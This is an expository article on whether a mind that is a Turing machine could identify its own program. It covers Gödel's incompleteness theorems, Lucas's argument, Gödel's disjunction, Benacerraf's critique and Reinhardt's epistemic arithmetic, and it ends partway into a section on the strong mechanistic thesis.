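# Whether a mind could know which program it is running

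## Programs, proofs and Gödel's theorems

A person can be certain that a phone runs some program without knowing which one. Philosophers and logicians have asked whether people are in a similar position towards their own minds. If the mind, or at least the part of it that does mathematics, works by a program, could a person find out which program it is? Logicians took up the question because of two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about what a system of axioms and rules can and cannot prove. Some philosophers have concluded from the theorems that no mind is a machine. Gödel himself, and later the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, concluded more cautiously that a mind might be a machine and be unable to tell which one.

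### Programs and the lists they produce

The standard account of a program goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a Turing machine as a theoretical machine with a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step it reads the symbol in one square. That symbol and the machine's present state determine what it writes there, where it moves and which state comes next. The program is the list of instructions for what to do in each case. One example in the encyclopedia uses only two instructions. In state 1, if the machine reads 0, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. On a tape full of 0s, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Logicians generally accept that some Turing machine could carry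 out any calculation that follows fixed mechanical rules, including a phone's, given enough time and tape.

A program is a finite text, and logicians code finite texts as whole numbers, much as a computer stores a document as zeros and ones. The number that codes a program is its index. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, one can think of an index as a name for a program. Anyone who has the index can work out the program's instructions from it. Programs with different indices can still behave the same way. For example, adding one step that adds 7 and another that subtracts it again produces a different program, with a different index but the same output. Because such steps can be added any number of times, every computable function has infinitely many indices.

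Some programs go on listing things forever without stopping. W_e is the set of everything that the program with index e eventually lists, whether numbers or sentences of mathematics. (Textbooks often define W_e as the set of inputs on which program e halts, which gives the same collection of sets.) Someone who watches the program for long enough will see any given sentence in W_e appear, but they may never be able to tell by watching that a sentence is not in W_e, because as far as they know it could still appear later.

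A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical check can decide whether any given text is a correct proof in it. A program can therefore list all the theorems of a formal system F and nothing else. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a proof in F, and prints the last line of each proof it finds.

It is less obvious how to turn a program that lists sentences, along with everything that follows from them by logic, into a formal system. A machine must be able to recognise the system's axioms, but the program may take arbitrarily long to reach a particular sentence. The logician William Craig solved this problem by building each sentence's position in the list into an axiom. If the program's nth sentence is A, the axiom is "A and A and … and A", with n copies of A. A machine can check a candidate axiom by counting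 the copies, running the program until it has listed that many sentences, and seeing whether the last one is A. Formal systems and theorem-listing programs are therefore equivalent, which Koellner (2018) treats as uncontroversial in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

Mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine, can be stated precisely as the claim that some program lists all and only the mathematical sentences an idealised mathematician can prove. This mathematician has unlimited time, memory and attention, and makes no mistakes. Koellner explicitly sets aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love.

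### What Gödel proved

The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of its axioms give the basic facts about counting up by one, adding and multiplying. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Each property that the language of PA can express has its own induction axiom. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

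A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent system can be unsound, just as a story can be free of contradictions and still be false.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every consistent formal system F that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a sentence in its language that F neither proves nor refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the proof, which begins by coding sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "x codes a proof in F of the sentence with code y" becomes a statement about numbers that F can check case by case. Gödel then showed how to construct a sentence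 G for which F proves that G holds exactly if no number codes a proof of G in F.

Suppose F did prove G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can verify this by plain calculation. So F proves that G has a proof, which by the construction amounts to proving not-G, and F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G. And because G holds exactly if it has no proof in F, G is true. (To show that F doesn't refute G either, one needs an assumption a little stronger than consistency, or else the more elaborate sentence that Rosser devised.)

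The second theorem concerns a sentence that logicians write as Con(F), which expresses in arithmetical terms that F is consistent. For Peano arithmetic, Con(PA) is the sentence

no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1.

Con(F) only needs to rule out a proof of 0 = 1, because a system that proves any contradiction proves every statement. The last paragraph's argument that F does not prove G if F is consistent is itself reasoning about numbers, and F is strong enough to reproduce it. So F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which no consistent F does. Therefore a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it does not prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

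So PA does not prove Con(PA). This is no reason to distrust PA. Mathematicians have proved Con(PA), but only outside PA. Koellner's example is second-order arithmetic, a stronger system whose axioms also cover sets of numbers, and which proves Con(PA). Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and the pattern continues with each higher order.

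Adding the axiom not-Con(PA) to PA produces a consistent but unsound system. If the addition led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which it doesn't, so the enlarged system is consistent. It is unsound because it proves a falsehood, namely that PA is inconsistent. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J.R. Lucas (1961) describes a system of this type, ordinary axioms plus the negation of the Gödel sentence, and rightly dismisses it as unsound. Yet near the start of the same paper he writes that a consistent system proves nothing false. The mistake doesn't affect his argument there, because he needs the claim only for G. G is the statement that no number has a certain checkable property. If G were false, some number would have the property and F could confirm it by calculation, so an F that also proved G would contradict itself.

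### Con(F) requires the program of F

To write down Con(F), one needs the program of F, because the phrase "codes a proof in F" abbreviates a long formula that contains F's axioms and rules. The English sentence "The system in tonight's lecture is consistent" is not a sentence of arithmetic, and logic alone can't turn it into one; somebody has to look up the axioms. Someone who wrote out Con(W_0), Con(W_1), Con(W_2) and so on would eventually write a right sentence, but would not know which one it was.

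Even knowing every sentence that F proves would not be enough. A program could list the theorems of PA but omit any sentence that contradicts one already on the list. Since PA is consistent, this program never omits anything, so it lists exactly PA's theorems. Yet PA easily proves that this cautious program never lists both a sentence and its negation, and does not prove the same of the ordinary program. This does not contradict the second theorem, because PA cannot prove that the cautious program lists everything PA proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example, a version of Rosser's device, to explain why the manner of presentation "makes all the difference" for the second theorem. A consistency sentence is about a particular program, so two programs with the same output can have consistency sentences of very different strength.

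### Lucas's argument

Lucas used the first theorem to argue against mechanism. A machine, he argues, is a concrete instance of a formal system, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some system F. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, F has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce. A human being, standing outside the system, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the mind can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help the mechanist, since the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does a machine with a built-in routine for adding one Gödel sentence after another. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must first put forward a definite machine, and Lucas then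 finds a true sentence that it cannot produce.

To make that move, Lucas needs the machine's program so that he can write its Gödel sentence. He also needs to know that the machine is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that an inconsistent machine will prove the Gödel sentence along with everything else. Hilary Putnam had already raised the problem of consistency in 1960, against an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's reasoning establishes that the sentence is true *if* F is consistent, and F proves that conditional too.

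### A program can contain its own text

One might suspect that no program could ever have its own code to work with. A program that contained a full description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. In fact programmers write such things for amusement. This program, in the language Python, prints exactly its own two lines:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
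print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. The second replaces the %r in that text with a copy of the original text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (Inside the stored text, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The program avoids an infinite regress by using the stored text both as the pattern for what to print and as the material that fills the pattern.

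Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any task. A convenient form of his recursion theorem is that for every computable procedure f with two inputs, there is a program with index n that does, on any input y, what f does on the inputs n and y. So whatever a program could do if it were given its own code, some program does without being given it. If f ignores y and returns its first input, the theorem yields a program that prints its own index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a few more examples, including a program that adds its own index to any number it receives.

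So a machine can have its own code without paradox. A theorem-listing program can compute its own index e, then assemble and display the sentence Con(W_e). But if the program is consistent, that sentence is not among its theorems. Adding the sentence as an axiom does not remove this limit. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that lists everything provable from the axioms of PA plus Con(W_e), where e is the program's own index. The construction is valid, but the resulting system proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and the added axiom is false.

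Someone could also have a program's text without knowing what the program does. H.G. Rice proved in 1953 that no mechanical method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Someone might still work this out for one particular program. But a mathematician could conceivably have the text of a program that lists exactly the sentences she can prove and not recognise it as hers.

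### Some program, and which program

She might still be sure that there is such a program. On the morning after a lottery draw, anyone who has heard that there was a winner knows that somebody won, but hardly anyone knows of a particular person that he or she won. "There is someone whom I know to have won" is a much stronger claim than "I know that someone won", though the wording is similar. Knowing that the winner won doesn't justify the stronger claim, because it doesn't tell you who the winner is.

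"I know that some program is mine" does not imply "there is a program that I know to be mine". Similarly, the owner of an ordinary phone knows that some program is running on it, but there is no program that she knows to be the phone's. She can call it "the program on this phone" in conversation, but nobody can calculate an index or write down a consistency sentence from that description. A mathematician who came to believe, on the evidence of brain science, that her mind is a machine might be in the same position. She would be sure that for some number e, W_e is exactly the set of sentences she can prove, but she would not know which number e is.

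## Gödel and Benacerraf: a mind might be a machine and be unable to tell which

Sixteen years before Benacerraf, Gödel described a mind that might be a machine but be unable to tell which one. He did so on 26 December 1951 at Brown University, in the Gibbs Lecture, an annual lecture of the American Mathematical Society. Near the start he remarked that nobody had adequately discussed what his theorems imply for philosophy. He never published the lecture. The English text came out in 1995, after his death, and a Polish translation followed, Gödel (2018), *O pewnych zasadniczych twierdzeniach dotyczących podstaw matematyki i wnioskach z nich płynących*.

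### Objective and subjective mathematics

Gödel used the term "mathematics proper" for mathematical statements that are true outright, such as 2 + 2 = 4, rather than true only if certain axioms hold, as the theorems of geometry are. Anyone who tries to write down axioms for all of it finds no natural place to stop. Gödel's example was set theory, where one starts with the whole numbers and adds axioms about sets of whole numbers, then about sets of those sets, and so on through all the finite levels. One can then collect everything obtained so far and begin again. Any rule for continuing suggests a further axiom that the rule did not produce. Mathematicians seldom notice this because, by Gödel's estimate, 99.9% of the mathematics of 1951 fits into the first three levels. But the higher axioms also settle questions about whole numbers that the lower ones leave open.

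Gödel warned that a mind's ability to always find another axiom does not rule out that it follows a fixed list of instructions. He separated objective mathematics, all true mathematical propositions, from subjective mathematics, all those that people can demonstrate. No sound formal system contains the whole of objective mathematics, since each one misses at least the truth that it is consistent. For subjective mathematics, the theorems do not rule out a finite rule, in other words a program, that produces every axiom people can find evident.

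If there is such a rule, Gödel continued, "we with our human understanding could certainly never know it to be such" (quoted at length in Fano and Graziani 2011, *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*). His reason is that if people knew, with mathematical certainty, that everything the rule produces is true, they would also know that it never produces a contradiction. This is mathematical knowledge, and by the second incompleteness theorem the rule does not yield it. But the rule was supposed to yield all the mathematics people can know.

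Gödel pointed out in a footnote that someone can make a weaker claim without contradiction, namely that he expects to see that each of the rule's axioms is true when he comes to it. He can examine the axioms one by one for as long as he likes, but he cannot establish with mathematical certainty that all of them are true.

Gödel allowed that people might come to believe the general statement empirically, by induction from many cases. In another footnote he imagined a brain science, far more advanced than that of his day, which had established that the brain is a machine in Turing's sense and accounts for all mental phenomena. It had also described exactly the structure of the part that does mathematics and how that part works. People would then know which machine they are as securely as they know anything in biology. Gödel added that they might completely understand how this mechanism works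 physically, and that only the insight that it must always give true results, or even consistent ones, would be beyond human reason.

Such a machine could easily misjudge itself. It could extend any formal system it recognises as sound to a stronger one by adding the system's consistency sentence. The only system it could not extend this way is one it cannot recognise as sound, so it would never see the method fail. Gödel wrote that the machine would mistake its failure to understand itself for the mind's "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

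### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel concluded from this that either no program produces all the axioms evident to the human mind, so that the mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no humanly conceivable proof could settle. Both may be true.

To see why at least one must be true, suppose that some program F lists exactly the mathematical sentences people can prove. Whatever people can prove in the relevant sense is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent, which makes Con(F) true. F doesn't list Con(F), so people cannot prove it. They cannot prove its negation either, because the negation is false. Whether F is consistent is therefore a mathematical question that people can never settle by proof.

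Gödel stated the second possibility in terms of Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations. An easy example is whether, for every whole number y from 0 upwards, there are whole numbers a, b, c and d such that a² + b² + c² + d² = y. Lagrange proved in 1770 that there are. Every consistency sentence is equivalent to a question of this form, though usually a much longer one. So if the mind is a machine, there is some question of this form that it can never answer.

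Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, he was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he could prove either. He also held that both halves of the disjunction count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, its work cannot reduce to that of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unanswerable mathematical questions, mathematics cannot be a mere human creation, since a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. The last premise is hard to accept, because the people who invented chess fixed every rule of the game without knowing whether White can force a win.

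Gödel returned to the subject in conversations with the logician Hao Wang. In a remark that Koellner quotes from Wang's record, Gödel says that a theorem-proving computer equivalent to human mathematical intuition remains possible, though he thinks it highly unlikely for other reasons. If such a computer exists, he says, people either do not know its exact specification or do not know that it works correctly. He also told Wang that to refute mechanism, logicians would first have to resolve the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. They would then have "a clear proof that mind is not machine".

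In 1972 Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that knows its own program completely. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some machines can print and use their own code, so having the program is not itself contradictory. Gödel's remark to Wang suggests that a contradiction arises only if the machine can also prove that the program is correct.

### Benacerraf's criticism of Lucas

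Gödel's lecture was still unpublished when the philosopher Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) examined Lucas's argument that a mind is not a machine because it can prove the Gödel sentence of any machine. He thought the argument failed as stated, so he rebuilt it as carefully as he could and worked out what the improved version proves.

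Part of the trouble with Lucas's argument is that "prove" is ambiguous. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud, whose Gödel sentence is H. If proving H means deriving it from Maud's axioms by Maud's rules, then Maud can't do it, but neither can Lucas. If it means deriving H in some consistent formal system or other, the task is trivial, because H has a one-line proof in the system formed by adding H to Maud's axioms. But Maud can verify that proof too, so Lucas still has no advantage. Lucas must have in mind some absolute kind of provability that is not tied to any one system and that guarantees truth. Benacerraf complains that Lucas never makes clear whether there is such a thing, but grants it for the sake of argument.

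Benacerraf was also unimpressed by Lucas's game against the mechanist. The mechanist is human, and if human beings are machines, they may be fairly simple ones that cannot design anything as complicated as themselves. Lucas might then win every round against every human opponent, and some machine might do equally well in his place.

### The derivation

Benacerraf writes his reconstruction in the first person, but any mathematician could take his place. Let S be the set of sentences she can prove, in the absolute sense, and let S* be S together with everything that follows from it by elementary logic. The two sets may differ, because some deductions could be too long or complicated for her to follow.

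She can reason that whatever she can prove is true, and that logic leads from truths only to further truths, so everything in S* is true and S* is consistent. This reasoning is itself a proof, so the statement "S* is consistent" belongs to S. The second incompleteness theorem does not forbid this, because it applies only to formal systems and nobody has yet assumed that S* is one. In the same way, she can prove more generally that any W_x that lies entirely within S* is consistent.

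Now suppose that there is a program, with index j, for which three things hold:

- (a) She can prove that W_j contains basic arithmetic.
- (b) She can prove that W_j lies within S*.
- (c) S* does in fact lie within W_j.

For (a), Benacerraf requires only the theory Q, which is much weaker than Peano arithmetic and has no induction axioms. In both (a) and (b), "she can prove" means strictly that the statement belongs to S*. Assumption (c) follows from mechanism, because if some program lists exactly what she can prove, another can list S* by running the first and generating all the logical consequences of its output. Unlike the other two assumptions, (c) only has to be true; she need not be able to prove it or even suspect it.

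A contradiction follows in five steps.

1. She can prove that W_j is consistent if it lies within S*. By (b), she can prove that it does lie within S*. So "W_j is consistent" belongs to S*.
2. She now translates this into arithmetic. The index j gives her the program, and from the program she writes down the sentence Con(W_j). She can prove that, for any program whose output includes basic arithmetic, this sentence holds exactly if the output is consistent. By (a), W_j is such an output. So Con(W_j) belongs to S*.
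3. By (c), everything in S* is also in W_j. So program j lists Con(W_j), the sentence that expresses its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, W_j is inconsistent.
5. Whatever she can prove is true, so by (b) W_j really does lie within S*. The contradiction in W_j is therefore in S* as well. But S* is consistent.

### Only the conjunction is false

The derivation shows only that (a), (b) and (c) never all hold. Lucas would conclude that (c) is false for every program, and that no machine can match the mathematician, but which condition fails depends on the program. If the program lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and the mathematician accepts all the axioms and knows that she does, then (a) and (b) hold and (c) fails, since she can also prove Con(PA). If the program instead lists every sentence in her language, true or false, then (a) and (c) hold and (b) fails,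 because she can't prove falsehoods.

If a program lists exactly S*, then (c) is true, so she cannot prove both (a) and (b). Specifically, she cannot prove (b), that all the program's output lies within S*. She can check that the program lists the axioms of Q, because there are only a handful and she can run it until all of them have appeared. If she is unsure whether it also lists everything that follows from them, she can add a routine that draws all logical consequences from the output. The routine adds no new sentences, because S* already contains its own consequences, but it makes (a) easy to prove for the enlarged program. If she could prove (b) for the original program, she could also prove it for the enlarged one, and the contradiction would return.

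Benacerraf concluded that all this seems consistent with a mind being a machine, provided its program is too complex for the mind to identify. In his words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". He didn't prove that this possibility is consistent, but William Reinhardt did in 1985, for a formal theory of what a mind can know. Lucas objected that a machine nobody can identify explains nothing about the mind.

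A mind might also fail to be a machine while proving less than some machine does, which would not support Lucas's claim that the mind can prove more than any machine. A simple program lists all the whole numbers, but there are sets of whole numbers that no program lists exactly. Similarly, the sentences a person can prove might all be among the theorems of some sound program without being the exact output of any program.

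Benacerraf thought that philosophical uses of Gödel's theorems usually go wrong in the same way. Someone might believe that, of any sentence of *Principia Mathematica* (Whitehead and Russell's system of logic and mathematics) and its negation, exactly one is true, and also that the system proves all and only its true sentences. Rosser's version of the first theorem shows that these beliefs are incompatible, but not which one to give up. A person who says that Gödel has refuted one of them is tacitly holding on to the other. Lucas likewise holds on to the idea that people could recognise their own program if they had one.

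### Names that reveal the program

The derivation depends on how the mathematician refers to the machine. Benacerraf calls a name transparent if a mechanical procedure can recover the machine's program from it. "W_j" is transparent because j is the program's code number, but "the machine in this skull" is not.

Suppose that her mind is a machine and that she calls it Fred, defined as whichever machine lists S*. Under that name she can easily prove (b), since Fred's output lies within S* by definition. She can also prove that Fred is consistent, because she has already proved that S* is. But she is stuck at step 2, because she needs Fred's program to write down its consistency sentence, and she can't get the program from the name. She has proved a statement about whatever machine fits a description, and the second incompleteness theorem does not apply to that statement. Benacerraf says that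 someone who doesn't know his own program can go on proving his own consistency, but not in an arithmetic way.

Benacerraf says that Lucas overlooks how much depends on how the machine is presented to him. In Benacerraf's example, someone hands Lucas a black box that prints theorems and tells him not to look inside. Lucas can prove that the box, if consistent, has a Gödel sentence that it will never print. But he cannot identify this sentence unless he can work out the program from the output, and Benacerraf sees no reason to suppose that he can.

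Two boxes illustrate the difficulty. The first prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The second does the same for a billion lines and then prints 0 = 1. Someone who has seen a million lines from each cannot tell them apart, although only the first box's consistency sentence is true. A person trying to discover her own program is in a similar position if her only evidence is the mathematics she has produced so far. Benacerraf thinks her problem is even more acute, since she may have no way at all to discover an index for her program.

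### Failing to recognise a copy

The conclusion so far is that a machine cannot tell which machine it is. Benacerraf notices that his derivation proves more, because (c) only has to be true, so the mathematician never uses the information that the machine is herself.

Suppose a stranger gives her a computer and a full printout of its program, and that, unknown to both of them, the program is exactly hers. She can read the instructions, run them and study them for as long as she likes, but she will never be able to prove both that the computer's output contains basic arithmetic and that she can prove everything in it. If she could, the five steps would apply. She may well be able to confirm each theorem as it is printed, just as Gödel said that people might see one evident axiom after another to be true, but she cannot prove that she will always be able to do so.

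Benacerraf explained the result to one person who concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible. This person reasoned that if people are not machines, psychology has no mechanism to discover, and if they are, there are things they cannot know about themselves or about anyone with the same output. Benacerraf declined to take sides. He summed up what Gödel's theorems imply by saying that if he is a Turing machine, he is "barred by my very nature" from obeying Socrates' injunction to know thyself.

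That goes further than the derivation, which is only about proof. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, makes the more careful claim that, for every e, if a suitably idealised version of himself is machine e, then he cannot prove with mathematical certainty that he is e. He might still have very good inductive evidence for it. Shapiro adds that Gödel had made essentially this point in the Gibbs Lecture, and Gödel's imagined brain scientists would have this kind of evidence. The mathematician with the stranger's computer could have it too. If she checked a million of its theorems and could prove every one, she might reasonably bet that she would never find one she couldn't prove.

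Gödel's version also rests on a weaker assumption than Benacerraf's. Benacerraf assumes that the mathematician can prove that a machine's whole output lies within her own. She could then prove that its output is true, since she takes everything she proves to be true. Gödel assumes only that she knows the output is true, however she came to know it. Benacerraf acknowledges that he could have assumed even less, that she can prove the machine consistent. He started from the stronger assumption to give some reason why Lucas might think he could prove the machine consistent.

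### Mathematical and philosophical premises

The derivation uses some ordinary mathematics, namely the incompleteness theorems, the coding of programs by numbers, the equivalence of theorem-listing programs and formal systems, and the fact that Con(W_x) correctly expresses the consistency of W_x. Its other assumptions are philosophical. Benacerraf thinks this is unavoidable, because no theorem yields an interesting philosophical conclusion without some philosophical assumptions. He also leaves open whether Turing machines are the only machines that matter for mechanism.

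The argument makes a large philosophical assumption that there is a definite set S of everything a mathematician could prove. Any actual mathematician proves only finitely many theorems, and Fano and Graziani point out that no finite collection of theorems, however large, determines a single algorithm that produces them. S is therefore an idealisation, and they think it requires a modest form of Platonism. On their view, there must be a fact about what correct mathematical reasoning would lead to if people carried it on indefinitely, but there need not be a realm of numbers outside space and time. Benacerraf simply joins Lucas in assuming that a person can internalise rules and so have their whole output in some sense at her disposal.

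Another premise is that the mathematician proves only truths and may use this fact about herself in a proof. Without it, she can't show that S* is consistent, so the derivation can't begin. Benacerraf finds Lucas's assurances on this point unconvincing and remarks that he might be an inconsistent Turing machine. If the premise is false, the mind could still be a machine, but we lose the reason for thinking it couldn't identify its program, since a machine that sometimes proves falsehoods can list its own consistency sentence along with everything else.

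The derivation also treats the mathematician's reflections on what she can prove as proofs, just like her proofs about numbers. In an appendix, Benacerraf shows that principles very similar to the ones he used lead to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. He hoped that some repaired version would preserve his argument. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is less hopeful, arguing that paradoxes of this kind reveal a subtle inconsistency in the concept of mathematical knowledge itself. He thinks people can ignore the inconsistency in most contexts, but that it makes the concept unsuitable as the basis for a serious philosophical argument.

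## Knowing that one is some machine and knowing which

Benacerraf's argument relies on principles about what a mathematician can prove, and very similar principles contradict one another. In 1985 the logicians William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro, following work by John Myhill, published theories that keep most of these principles and avoid the contradiction. Such theories, known as epistemic arithmetic, let logicians work out which forms of mechanism conflict with Gödel's theorems. A mathematician who is a machine can consistently know that some program lists everything she can know, but she cannot know which program it is.

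### The axioms

The language of epistemic arithmetic is the language of Peano arithmetic plus one symbol, K, read "it can be known that", where "known" means known by mathematical proof. K can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains K. So K(1 + 1 = 2) means that the idealised mathematician can know that 1 + 1 = 2, and KK(1 + 1 = 2) means that she can know that she can know it.

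Four axioms govern K, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas and the arrow means "if … then":

1. Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of pure logic.
2. If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.
3. If Kφ, then φ.
4. If Kφ, then KKφ.

The third axiom, factivity, is that whatever the mind knows is true. The first, that the mind knows every truth of logic, is extremely generous, since most of these truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* accepts it as a concession to the opponents of mechanism, who want to show that the mind surpasses every program. If they cannot show this for a mind that powerful, weaker assumptions won't help them.

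The theory also contains the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas that contain K. Putting K in front of any of these axioms gives another axiom, so the mathematician knows arithmetic and the four principles about her own knowledge. In particular, she knows each instance of factivity, K(Kφ → φ). This has to be assumed separately, because a mind can be right about everything without knowing that it is. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives the example of a machine that knows exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic, all of which are true, but doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

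It follows that she can know everything the theory proves. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, say A, B and C. The statement "if A, then if B, then if C, then the conclusion" is a truth of logic, so she knows it by axiom 1. She also knows A, B and C, so she knows the conclusion by three uses of axiom 2. The same reasoning works for a proof with an additional premise only if she can know that premise.

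### Why K is not a property of code numbers

Having a proof in the formal system F is a property of the code numbers of sentences. If knowability were also a property of code numbers, Gödel's method would produce a sentence D equivalent to "D cannot be known". If the mind could know D, D would be true, so the mind could not know it. Therefore the mind cannot know D, and D is true. But this argument proves D from principles the mind knows, so the mind can know D after all. The contradiction does not depend on any assumption about machines. Koellner attributes results of this type to Gödel, Myhill, Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason.

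In epistemic arithmetic K attaches directly to a formula, as the word "not" does, so Gödel's method can't produce D. A quick way to check that the theory is consistent is to delete every K from it. Axiom 1 then leaves truths of logic, axiom 2 becomes the rule that φ → ψ and φ together give ψ, and the other two become "if φ, then φ". Any contradiction in epistemic arithmetic would therefore become one in Peano arithmetic. Deleting K amounts to reading "can be known" as "is true". Alexander (2012) uses this reading in several proofs in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* and points out that it would be impossible if K were a property of code numbers.

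### Three theses

Since K only attaches to one formula at a time, the language has no direct way to express "every sentence she can know". Koellner adds a truth predicate, with the usual rules for it (for example, "A or B" is true exactly if A is true or B is true). One can then say that the sentences of arithmetic she can know are exactly those in W_e, the output of the program with index e. Abbreviating this as K = W_e, and writing ∃e for "there is a program e such that", Reinhardt's three theses are:

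- The weak mechanistic thesis, ∃e (K = W_e). Some program lists exactly what she can know.
- The strong mechanistic thesis, K ∃e (K = W_e). She can know that some program lists exactly what she can know.
- The super-strong mechanistic thesis, ∃e K (K = W_e). There is a particular program of which she can know that it lists exactly what she can know.

The strong and super-strong theses differ only in the order of K and ∃e. In the strong thesis K comes first, so she needs to know only that there is such a program, as someone can know that a lottery had a winner without knowing who won. In the super-strong thesis ∃e comes first, so there must be a particular number, say 7,301, for which she can know the sentence "K = W_7301". Such an index is a transparent name in Benacerraf's sense.

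The super-strong thesis implies the strong one, since someone who knows that program 7,301 lists what she can know can infer that some program does. The strong thesis implies the weak one because whatever is known is true.

One can also express mechanism without a truth predicate, one formula at a time. For a formula φ(x) about numbers, the weak thesis becomes the claim that some program lists exactly the numbers x for which she can know φ(x). A program that lists everything she can know is easy to convert into a program for each formula. To list the numbers she can know to be prime, for example, one runs the original program and prints n whenever the sentence "n is prime" appears.

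### The super-strong thesis is inconsistent

Koellner credits the refutation of the super-strong thesis to Reinhardt's *Absolute versions of incompleteness theorems* (1985). The refutation needs only one formula, "x is not in W_x", which means that program x never lists its own index. A mind can easily know this for some programs, such as one that stops immediately without listing anything.

Suppose that she knows her own program. She can then write a second program that runs the first and prints n whenever the sentence "n is not in W_n" appears. Let e be the index of this second program. She knows what it does, so

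she can know that, for every x, x is in W_e exactly when she can know that x is not in W_x.

In symbols, this is K∀x(x ∈ W_e ↔ K(x ∉ W_x)). The number e is itself one of the values of x. For x = e,

she can know that e is in W_e exactly when she can know that e is not in W_e.

A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. Suppose that e is in W_e. By the equivalence, she can know that e is not in W_e. Whatever she can know is true, so e is not in W_e, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore e is not in W_e.
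2. Step 1 is a proof from two premises. One is the equivalence, which she can know. The other is an instance of factivity, "if she can know that e is not in W_e, then e is not in W_e", and she can know that too. So she can also know the conclusion, that e is not in W_e.
3. By the equivalence, if she can know that e is not in W_e, then e is in W_e. This contradicts step 1.

Step 1 requires factivity to be true, but step 2 requires her to know that it is true. Alexander proves the same theorem slightly differently and also finds that only one point in the proof depends on knowledge of factivity. Without that knowledge the contradiction disappears, and Alexander has constructed a truthful machine that knows its own program but doesn't know that it is truthful.

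Church's thesis is the principle that a program can carry out any calculation that follows fixed mechanical rules. Reinhardt (1985), in *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory*, considers properties of numbers such that, whenever a number has the property, the mathematician can know that it does. His variant is that for every such property some program lists exactly the numbers that have it. In the strongest form, if she can know that a property is of this type, then there is a particular program that she can know lists exactly the numbers with that property. She can know that the property "she can know that x is not in W_x" is of this type, because whatever she can know she can know that she can know (axiom 4). The strongest form therefore implies the first displayed statement above, which the three steps refute. Reinhardt mentions without proof that the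 strongest form is refutable and calls this essentially Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The only diagonal argument he writes out uses a formula θ(x) equivalent to "program x does not list the sentence θ(x)". The formula "x is not in W_x" serves the same purpose more simply, because x is both the program's index and the number it might list.

The refutation also shows why the paradox about D returns. Epistemic arithmetic blocks D because K is not a property of code numbers, but "is in W_e" is such a property. If she knows that the two coincide, she can use W_e in place of K, and Gödel's method works again. Alexander's proof uses a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence is not in W_e.

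Minds that are not machines face a similar limit. Koellner reports another theorem of Reinhardt's, which replaces W_e with any property F that the language of epistemic arithmetic can express, even if no program lists the sentences that have F. Suppose a mind satisfies the axioms for K and can know, for each sentence, that the sentence is true if it has F. Then there is some sentence that the mind can know and can also know to lack F. For example, the language can define the set of everything that follows from Peano arithmetic together with all true sentences of the form "program x never lists y", although no program lists this set. A mind that satisfied the axioms and knew exactly these sentences of arithmetic would not be a machine, but it still could not identify that definition as a description of its own knowledge.

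### Where the argument stops under the strong thesis

Suppose only that the weak thesis is true. One can still build the second program from hers, so some number e is in W_e exactly when she can know that e is not in W_e. But she may not know this equivalence.

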